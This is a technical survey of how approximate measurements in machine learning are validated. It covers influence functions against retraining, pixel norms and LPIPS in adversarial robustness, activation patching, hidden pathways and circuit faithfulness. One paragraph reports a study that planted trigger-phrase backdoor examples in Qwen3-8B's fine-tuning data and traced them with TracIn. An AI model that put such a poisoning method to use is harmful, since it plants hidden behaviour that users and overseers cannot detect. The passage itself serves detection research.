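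In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that the predicted effects of removing groups of training examples from real datasets correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects, even where the absolute and relative errors were large. Their analysis shows that this correlation need not hold in general. In a model with many parameters, one group may supply most of the curvature in some direction and another group very little, so the correction factor for the predicted effect can differ between groups of the same size.

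*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to the influence estimate for large groups, which improved the correlation between estimates and retraining results for linear models. In the example, extending the expansion in ε by one order changes the estimate for removing 4 and 10 from −1.2 to −1.68.

### Early failures on deep networks

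Koh and Liang claimed that the estimates could still be informative for non-convex models, where the theory does not hold. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested this claim in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* by comparing the estimates with the results of retraining for a range of networks. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, because they could compute the exact Hessian for the small networks they trained on it.

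One study compared influence estimates with the results of retraining, using the test point with the highest loss and the most influential sixth of the training points. For a small network, the Spearman (rank) correlation was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. In a separate test, widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also lowered it. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with an approximate one made only a marginal difference on Iris, so that approximation wasn't the main problem there.

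Basu and colleagues attributed the low correlation between influence estimates and retraining results to error in the Taylor approximation, which grew with the curvature of the loss. However, removing weight decay also made the Hessian singular, so they had to add damping, which changes what the formula estimates. On ImageNet, they found that the retraining results were noisy, which could also lower the correlation.

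### What the damped estimate tracks

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from training that continues from θ*.
2. Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from θ*, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
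3. If training hadn't converged, more training changes the parameters whether or not an example is missing.
4. The response to reweighting isn't exactly linear.
5. The solver finds the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

On tasks from regression to language modelling, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. Linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller for most networks. In a retraining check, researchers can partly control for the third part by also continuing training on the full training set for the same number of steps and subtracting that result.

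Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that the damped estimate does approximate, the proximal Bregman response. It is the change in parameters, starting from the trained θ*, that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ D(hᵢ(θ), hᵢ(θ*)) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²

where hᵢ is the network's output on training example i. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function at the new output lies above its tangent at the old one. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The objective therefore rewards a higher loss on z but penalises changes to the network's other outputs and its parameters. It doesn't require converged training, because both penalties are zero at θ* wherever training stopped.

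The mean example shows how the two targets come apart. These are the changes when 10 is removed:

| Damping λ | Retraining | Proximal Bregman response | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.667 | −0.600 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −0.122 | −0.120 |

Increasing the damping strength λ brings the influence estimate closer to the proximal response but moves both further from the result of retraining. Close agreement with the proximal response is therefore evidence that the linearisation and the solver work, but not that λ was chosen well.

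Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions aren't inherently fragile and accurately estimate the proximal response rather than the effect of retraining. They argue that this response is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. That may well be right, but a person who asks what a model would have learned without certain books is asking about retraining. Later work has still adopted the proximal response as its target. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for instance, checks its estimates for groups against the nonlinear proximal response instead of retraining.

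### Better inverse-Hessian products

Koh and Liang computed H⁻¹∇f with an iterative method based on the Neumann series. For a single number a between 0 and 1, the series is

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

Ten terms give 1.998 for a = 0.5, where the correct answer is 2, but only 9.6 for a = 0.01, where the correct answer is 100. Stopping early therefore shrinks the estimate in directions where the loss has little curvature, much as extra damping would. The method can need thousands of iterations.

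EK-FAC is a popular alternative that approximates each layer's curvature in a factored form that is easy to invert. It takes much less computation, but spending more computation doesn't make it more accurate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines EK-FAC with Neumann iterations in a method called ASTRA. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer and uses the EK-FAC factors to speed up the iterations, which then usually converge in fewer than 200 steps.

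To test ASTRA, the researchers trained models on 100 random halves of each dataset, with several random seeds per half. They predicted each model's output on a query by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its half, then computed the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs. For GPT-2, this took 1,000 fine-tuning runs. ASTRA reached a correlation of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. ASTRA's largest gain over EK-FAC was for ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA reached 0.6 with averaging and EK-FAC reached 0.25.

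This is compatible with the finding by Bae and colleagues that solver error is small. EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions for convolution layers, so replacing it can remove more error than refining an iterative solver would. In a further test, restricting the estimates to high-curvature directions lowered the correlation, which supports the explanation about curvature.

A correlation of 0.6 is a considerable improvement, but the estimates could still be far too small, as in the example of the mean when half the data are removed.

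Other methods avoid assuming convergence by following the training run. In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate how an example's influence changes from one training step to the next and add up the changes. They compared their estimates with actual retraining for the 30 most influential examples in each of three image-classification settings, and found them more accurate than those of earlier methods. This comparison doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for the rest of the dataset.

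### Different questions, different rankings

Methods for estimating influence often rank the same training examples differently. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes, approximation error and specification mismatch. Specification mismatch occurs when two methods estimate different quantities, so their rankings can differ even if both are exact. A full specification states which behaviour to measure, what to do to the training example, and how the model responds, for instance by one gradient step or full re-optimisation.

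Their main test used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Its regularised loss has a single minimum, so they could compute the targets very accurately. In each run they ranked 1,000 training examples for each of 1,000 queries, and changed one part of the specification at a time. They repeated the comparison with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

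| Specifications compared | τ, FashionMNIST | τ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Query loss and hard margin (lead over the best other class) | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Query loss and class score | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Removing the example and adding weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Removing the example and adding weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One training step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 0.058 |

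This is strong evidence that the specification matters on FashionMNIST. A researcher who treated a one-step score as a poor estimate of the inverse-Hessian response would mistake a difference in targets for approximation error.

The two values near zero for removal and added weight on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. The effects also agreed in sign for only 5% and 11% of the examples, even after Li and colleagues reversed signs where needed to make the two interventions comparable. A likely explanation is that the network hadn't fully converged, so re-optimising it moved the output in the same direction whichever example they altered. Reversing one of the signs would then make most effects appear to disagree. If so, these rows mostly measure the effect of the extra training that Bae and colleagues warned about.

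Two measures of influence can also rank examples similarly but disagree about whether an example helped or hurt. On FashionMNIST, the rankings from removing an example and from adding a weight of 0.00001 to it had a τ of 0.980, but the two measures agreed on the sign only 78% of the time. Shifting all the scores from one measure by the same amount could produce this pattern.

To measure approximation error alone, Li and colleagues compared each estimate with a target with the same specification. For the one-step target, agreement fell as the step grew, except when the behaviour was the class score, which is linear in the parameters of a logistic regression. For re-optimisation, agreement fell as the added weight grew and the new minimum moved away from the old one. The error therefore grows with distance from the linearisation point, as in the mean example.

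The choice of which behaviour to measure also mattered in a practical test. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, including 500 poisoned examples that taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. They then searched for the poisoned examples with TracIn, a method that adds up products of gradients over saved checkpoints. TracIn's average precision was 0.481 when it measured the loss on the whole response and 0.872 when it measured the score of the answer token, compared with 0.105 for a random ranking. Retraining without the 500 examples ranked highest by the answer score reduced the attack's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%. Removing the 500 poisoned examples reduced it to 5.0%.

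### Retraining on controlled data

For data that nobody planted, there is no list of the responsible examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, constructed an approximate one by controlling what the models could learn from. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and for each property they studied, they:

1. found the training sentences with the property, such as reflexives like "himself";
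2. trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences;
3. kept the test items that only the first model got right;
4. checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences for each item had the property.

To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus their influence on a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself". The second step confirmed that some abilities depended on the removed sentences. At 5.6 billion tokens, removing them lowered accuracy on words like "anymore", which usually need a negation, from 86% to 54%.

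With the best method, the share of top-ten sentences with the property was 86% for "there are few" constructions, 51% for the negation-dependent words and for certain questions, and 30% for reflexives. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the share was at most 35% for a model trained on a general corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best influence method on the questions, and did worse on the other properties.

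A low score here doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is wrong. Many of the other sentences were related to the test item, like "the boy hurt his knee" for the reflexive, and the model may have learned from them. The controls for facts were also weaker. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model recalled only 261 that the filtered one did not. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

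Other results do look like faults of the scoring. About 22% of the top sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of related sentences by removing them from the training data. They trained five small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon. They then retrained each model twice with the same initial weights and data order, once without these sentences and once without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency.

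Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the effect was specific to the phenomenon. Dai and colleagues chose the sentences with one set of test items and measured accuracy on another, so this is good evidence that the models depend on the sentences ranked as influential.

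For the five phenomena with enough examples, removing the influential sentences that lacked the phenomenon hurt performance more than removing 60,000 random sentences that contained it. The comparison favours the influential sentences, because only they were selected by rank. Still, it is a reason not to measure the accuracy of influence estimates by the share of top sentences with a property.

Dai and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect. The scores couldn't do so directly, because the researchers divide each one by a measure of the training gradient's size. To test calibration, one would add up the undivided scores of the removed sentences and compare the total with the measured change in loss. The 60,000 sentences are 2.5% of the corpus, and in the mean example, removing that share would make the true change only 2.5% larger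 than the estimate. A much larger discrepancy would suggest that one of the other assumptions was inaccurate.

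## When the reference measurement is itself a stand-in

Influence estimates can closely match the proximal Bregman response and still be wrong about what retraining would do. A gap like this can open whenever the reference value differs from what a claim is about. Let q be the quantity in the claim, r the reference value and e the estimate. Then

q − e = (q − r) + (r − e)

The second bracket is the approximation error, which is small when the estimate e is close to the reference value r. The first bracket concerns validity, or whether r measures what the claim is about, and comparing e with r can't test that. Robustness studies use the size of a perturbation as a stand-in for how different two images look to a person, and interpretability studies use interventions as a stand-in for how the network works without them.

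### Pixel norms and human perception

Early adversarial examples on ImageNet were so close to the original images that people couldn't tell them apart, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Most researchers measure closeness with a p-norm of the changes in pixel values. The 2-norm is the Euclidean length, the ∞-norm is the largest change to any value, and the 0-norm is the number of values that changed.

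A small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. As *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out, a slight rotation or shift gives a large norm although people hardly notice it, while removing a few important edges can change what people see and give a small norm. Some simple arithmetic shows the problem for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1:

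| Change | ∞-norm | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.03 | 12.2 |
| A black patch of 7 by 7 pixels turns white | 1 | 12.1 |
| A full-height edge between black and white moves sideways by one pixel | 1 | 25.9 |

The first change is usually hard to see and the second is obvious, but they have almost the same Euclidean length. The third is also hard to see, yet it is more than twice as long and has the largest possible ∞-norm.

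Studies with human participants support the same conclusion. *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested the 0-, 2- and ∞-norms. A larger study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), tested every p from 0 to infinity and found that none fitted human perception. Three alternatives also failed to fit it, including structural similarity, a standard measure of image quality, and the distance between a network's internal representations of the two images. The paper also surveyed 32 publications on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched perception well.

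Human judgement can serve as a reference value only if people largely agree. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants saw an image next to up to 20 altered copies and picked the five closest to it. Their choices were consistent, but they differed from a ranking by the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The study was small and included only students and researchers, but it suggests that people share a judgement that a better distance could match. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) provides a database of human scores for this purpose and uses it to evaluate 15 existing measures of image fidelity.

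### Measuring similarity with another network

The best-known learned distance is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the activations that two images produce in an image network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it in place of a norm to limit how far an attack may change an image. In a human study of seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how easily people noticed the changes.

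That seems to contradict the 2019 finding that network representations don't fit perception, but the two studies may have used different networks, images and ways of comparing activations. The 0.94 may also describe averages for the 21 combinations of attack and strength, in which case LPIPS could still be much less accurate for single images.

LPIPS is itself a neural network, so small perturbations can fool it too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes to an image often reverse which of two images such metrics rate as closer to a third, while people's judgements stay the same. Because this kind of error makes a metric report a difference that nobody sees, an attack limited by LPIPS would leave out some images it should include, and the classifier would look more robust than it is.

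The opposite error would be a small LPIPS distance between images that look different to people. An attacker who knows the metric could search for such pairs. The 2020 human study partly tested for this, because two of its seven attacks were designed around LPIPS. A new metric needs the same test, with people judging images optimised against it, even if it correlates well with human judgments on images from other attacks.

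### Norms as a minimum requirement

Despite these problems, research on norm-limited attacks continues, for instance in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), and there is a good argument for it. If a limit is so small that people can't see any change within it, a classifier that changes its answer within the limit has failed by any reasonable measure of similarity. The limit is also exact, so anyone can check whether an image satisfies it, and a verifier can prove a claim about every image within it, which isn't possible for "looks the same to a person".

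Under this argument, a failure is conclusive but a success is not, because a classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per value may still fail when the image moves by one pixel. The argument also holds only if the limit is small enough. A Euclidean limit of 13 allows the white patch in the table, and if the patch covers the part of the image that identifies the object, a different answer may be correct. To test a limit, researchers should show people the most visible changes it allows, since the perturbations an attack finds may be much harder to see.

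### Activations the model never produces

Interpretability has a similar problem with activation patching, which provides the reference value for attribution patching. After a patch, the rest of the network receives a combination of activations that may never occur on any real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that enough patches will produce points outside the original shape unless that shape is a box aligned with the axes.

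They also found that three common methods produce activations outside the natural distribution. One is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction or larger subspace so that patching it gives the intended answer. They stress that leaving the distribution doesn't by itself make a method's conclusions wrong, and distinguish harmless from pernicious cases.

A harmless divergence has no effect on the computation in question. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and a patch adds a vector v with Wv = 0, the layer's output stays the same. A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In a small example by Grant and colleagues, three ReLU units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. The patch adds the difference between the average activations of classes A and B to each class B input:

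| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches turn B into A, but the first does so through unit 3, which no natural input activates. We therefore can't learn anything from its success about how the network recognises A.

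Grant and colleagues support this diagnosis by moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, where the score is no longer positive. The nearest mixture is the average of the two A cases, which this network scores 0. The test is weaker than it looks because the correction also undoes the second patch, which worked through a unit that class A really uses. A mixture of natural activations can also be a state that the model never produces.

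Hidden pathways can also have delayed effects. In an extended version of the example, the patched input is still classified as A in some contexts but switches to a third class in others where a natural input would not. To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls patched activations towards natural ones. In an artificial task, training with only this penalty cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. They caution that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

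### A direction that creates the effect it seems to find

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how patching a direction can mislead. Their smallest example is a linear network that copies its input x to the output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

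An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1). Suppose a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, the same output as patching the third unit. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant unit turns that difference into a change in output.

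Attribution patching is exact here because the network is linear. The slope along the direction is √2 and the step is 2√2, so the estimated change is 4, the same as the true change. But a researcher who concluded that the network normally passes its signal along this direction would still be wrong.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the model has to choose between two names. They used DAS to find directions that seem to encode which name comes first, then patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders. The results show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

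| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP in layer 8 | −8% |
| Direction found by DAS in that MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Direction found by DAS in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

A disconnected part can't affect the output by itself, so removing it from a direction that the model uses should make little difference. This held in the residual stream, but in the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from the output.

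Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, where rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components.

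The first row of the table is better evidence for their view of GPT-2. Replacing the whole MLP's activations did not make the model favour the other name, so the natural difference between the prompts in that layer doesn't have the effect that DAS found. The layer could still contain two real signals that normally cancel, and DAS could have isolated one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, but the patching results alone can't rule it out.

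### Testing for hidden pathways downstream

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, to test whether such cases can be detected. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behave as before. Switching the pathways off after a successful patch shows whether the patch depended on them.

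Liu and Chen first tested the obvious warning sign, the distance between the patched activation and natural ones. They measured how well it worked by AUROC, the probability that a patch with the wrong mechanism gets a higher score than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On a task that requires choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading patches were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. This may be because a planted pathway lets a small change in the activation alter the model's choice.

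Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch:

1. For each later MLP neuron, record the range of its activation on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Rerun the patched model, forcing each neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, and divide by the typical preference on natural prompts.

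A score of 1 means that activity outside the natural ranges supplied as much preference as a typical prompt does. When planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, HPC had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model, but this is close to what the test is designed to detect. In a harder version, where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that compares combinations of activations helped in several cases, but was no better than chance for Qwen on the pronoun task.

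The experiment also shows that DAS tends to find hidden pathways when they exist. On the pronoun task, when Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the easily detected pathways, 81% to 100% of its successful patches relied mainly on them. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural downstream activity reduced the share of successful patches that relied mainly on these pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded on 87% to 89% of examples.

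In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches with standard methods had an HPC above 1. The main exception came when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen, about 30% of its remaining successes on a grammar task then had an HPC above 1, but none of 2,232 did in Pythia-6.9B. The Pythia result fits the view that the real signal extends beyond a few directions.

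These low rates are reassuring only about hidden pathways that involve out-of-range neurons. In tests with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of misleading patches that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that didn't. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention. Later layers may also compensate when HPC restricts earlier ones.

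### Circuits in altered surroundings

A patch can distort a measurement even when the replacement value is natural in its own prompt. To test a circuit, researchers usually keep its connections and replace the signals on all the others with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. They then compute a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the output matches the intact model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) that this score can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size, because the replacements also change the inputs of the components that remain. They call this effect context distortion.

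They started from published circuits and swapped some of the components for others, so that every altered circuit kept its original size. One set of prompts supplied the faithfulness scores. On a second set, they counted how often each circuit's answer matched the intact model's, or was correct in the case of Greater-Than, always using replacement values from other prompts. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second set. The table gives the share of misranked pairs of altered circuits, with the average loss from choosing the wrong one in percentage points:

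| Task | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.75) | 24.7% (6.27) | 19.5% (14.99) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.21) | 6.2% (1.09) | 53.4% (25.52) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.46) | 12.7% (3.63) | 18.6% (5.46) |

With zeros as the replacement values on the Greater-Than task, the score ranks pairs of circuits about as accurately as chance. It also misranks circuits found by automated methods, including the attribution patching method of Syed and colleagues. Even with replacement values from other prompts, it misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. More accurate estimates of each connection's effect wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the score used to choose between finished circuits.

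Some of the misrankings with replacement values from other prompts may be due to chance. Half of the 2,879 misranked pairs of altered circuits differed by one point or less. Each test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a point is only three answers out of 300. However, 333 of the misrankings involved a loss of at least five points.

To find the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs that persisted on new prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model, trying up to 50 random selections. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, including on new prompts. Restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough in 60 cases. This is good evidence that the surroundings affect the ranking. But 50 attempts might also reverse many correct rankings, so running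 the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how specific the effect is.

The measure used to compare circuits is also a stand-in, because it too replaces the signals outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. On this measure, the published docstring circuit matches the model's answers only 34% of the time, so even the starting point for that task reproduces the model's behaviour poorly.

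### Evidence for agreement and for validity

A sample of reference values is enough to establish that an approximation agrees with the reference, but whether the reference is valid depends on the claim. A successful patch is direct evidence that changing a direction can control the output, even if the patch works through a hidden pathway. To claim that the model normally uses the direction, the researcher also needs evidence that the patched run resembles natural ones.

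Researchers can sometimes get that evidence from natural prompts. They can look for prompts on which the activation already has roughly the replacement value, and check whether the later units and the output behave as they did after the patch. This works only if such prompts exist and are otherwise similar to the original.

Another option is to train the model on the intervention. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, measure an input token's importance by how much an output score falls when a mask replaces the token. They argue that this measurement is meaningful only if the model has learned to handle missing tokens, since replacing a token with zeros or a random word mostly tests how the model extrapolates. They train their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in randomly masked tokens, so masked inputs resemble its training data.

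This is a sensible solution for input tokens, but a mask in training hides a word that is still part of the sentence. Masking "not" therefore shows what the model predicts when it doesn't know that word, which may differ from what it would predict for a sentence that never contained it. The training also doesn't cover patches to internal activations, which could still put the model in an unfamiliar state.

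## A procedure for validating an approximation

A good reference value isn't enough to validate an approximation. The comparison can still mislead if it covers the wrong cases or too few of them, or if it measures the wrong kind of error. Suppose a researcher estimates the effects of 10,000 neurons on a model's answer by attribution patching, and wants to report the ten most important. A sound check would go as follows:

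1. Write down the claim and the quantity it needs. A claim about order needs different evidence from a claim about size.
2. Set the tolerance, the largest error that would leave the conclusion standing. Anyone who has already seen the errors can find a tolerance that they meet.
3. Test the gradient code with finite differences. Otherwise a bug may pass for curvature.
4. Choose a reference value and note whether it is exact, noisy or only a bound. An estimate that exceeds an upper bound must be wrong, but one that falls below it may be right.
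5. Vary the step count, random seed and numerical precision until the results settle. This keeps numerical noise out of the comparison.
6. Use the same step sizes, directions and data as the study. An estimate that is accurate for small random changes may fail for large or adversarial ones.
7. Draw the checks from the whole range of estimates. Checking only the large ones can expose components that the method overrated, but never an important one that it missed.
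8. Run the method on a model built to contain a known mechanism. This tests the final answer as well as the individual estimates.
9. Repeat the comparison after any change to the model or its training. Catastrophic overfitting, for example, can destroy local linearity within a few epochs.

### From a claim to a tolerance

"These ten neurons matter most" could mean that each of the ten has a large effect, that the ten are in the right order, or that no other neuron has a larger effect. The researcher can establish the first claim with ten exact patches. The third is much harder to support because it concerns the other 9,990 neurons.

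The tolerance for error depends on how the researcher will use the estimates. Suppose the researcher plans to ignore every neuron whose effect is below 0.10. An estimate of 0.02 can be too low by almost 0.08 without changing the decision, but an estimate of 0.09 must be too low by less than 0.01. Sometimes only errors in one direction matter. If an engineer uses the estimated distance to the decision boundary as a safety margin, an overestimate is dangerous, while an underestimate only makes the network look less robust than it is.

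### Getting the numbers to settle

A finite-difference test can fail on correct code. By default, PyTorch's gradcheck accepts a derivative that lies within 10⁻⁵ plus 0.1% of the finite-difference value, but these defaults assume double precision, according to its documentation. In *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, an ordinary linear layer failed the test in single precision. At that precision, an output near 1 has a rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The test subtracts two such outputs and divides by 2 × 10⁻⁶, so rounding alone can shift the estimated derivative by 0.06. The reply recommends converting everything to double precision or using a larger step of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

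Low precision can also make the reference value inaccurate. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the score is about 20, an exact patch with a true effect of 0.05 may appear to have no effect. The researcher would then think the estimate was wrong when the error was in the reference.

For methods that add up several steps, such as integrated gradients, the usual test is to double the number of steps and see how much the result changes. The remaining error is as large as that change if doubling halves the error, and a third of the change if doubling cuts the error to a quarter. Sarpong and Commey give an example in which 200 integration steps come within 1% of the result for 2,000. That shows the sum has converged, but a converged sum can still disagree with the reference, as integrated gradients did for Pythia-410M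 on the IOI task.

When the reference value is noisy, as with retraining, the researcher should measure the noise by repeating the reference measurement. If two independent sets of retraining runs correlate at 0.49, an estimate that matched the true average effects perfectly would correlate with either set at only √0.49 = 0.7. Without the second set, that 0.7 would look like a flaw in the estimate.

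### Matching the statistic to the claim

Suppose five components have true effects of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 10. The table compares three sets of estimates with these true effects. The slope is for a line fitted with the estimates on the x-axis and the true effects on the y-axis.

| Estimates | Correlation | Rank correlation | Slope | Median relative error | Wrong signs | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
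| Doubled: −4, −2, 2, 4, 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 10 |
| Raised by 1.5: −0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 11.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Largest effect missed: −2, −1, 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 10 |

Doubling every estimate leaves the correlation at exactly 1, because the correlation is proportional to the covariance divided by the standard deviation of the estimates, and both double. Even a perfect correlation therefore can't support a claim about size.

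Rank correlation is the natural measure for a claim about the order of components, but it gives every position equal weight. Among 10,000 neurons, it would hardly change if the method missed the most important one. For a claim about the top ten, the right measure is the share of the true top ten that the method finds. This requires computing the exact effect of every component, which may be feasible on one layer or a smaller model.

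To check size, the researcher can use the slope and the relative error together. The slope alone does not reveal the shift in the second row or the miss in the third, and a weak correlation can also reduce it below 1, as in the docstring experiment by Syed and colleagues. Relative error becomes meaningless for effects close to zero. Dividing the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute effects avoids that problem, but the largest effects then dominate the result.

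If a claim is about direction, such as that a neuron suppresses an answer, the validation should count how often the approximation gets the sign of an effect wrong. It makes sense to count only effects above some minimum size, since the sign of a negligible effect is mostly noise.

Worst-case claims depend on the largest errors, which a sample may miss. If the largest error among 60 randomly chosen components is 0.04, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all components have errors no larger than 0.04, but the rest could have errors of any size.

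### What 60 clean checks establish

Suppose the researcher draws 60 of the 10,000 neurons at random, patches each one exactly, and finds every estimate within tolerance. If a share p of all the estimates were out of tolerance, the chance that all 60 would pass is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 0.049, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. Up to about 490 of the 10,000 estimates could still be out of tolerance.

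| Random checks | Failures found | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures possible among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 770 |
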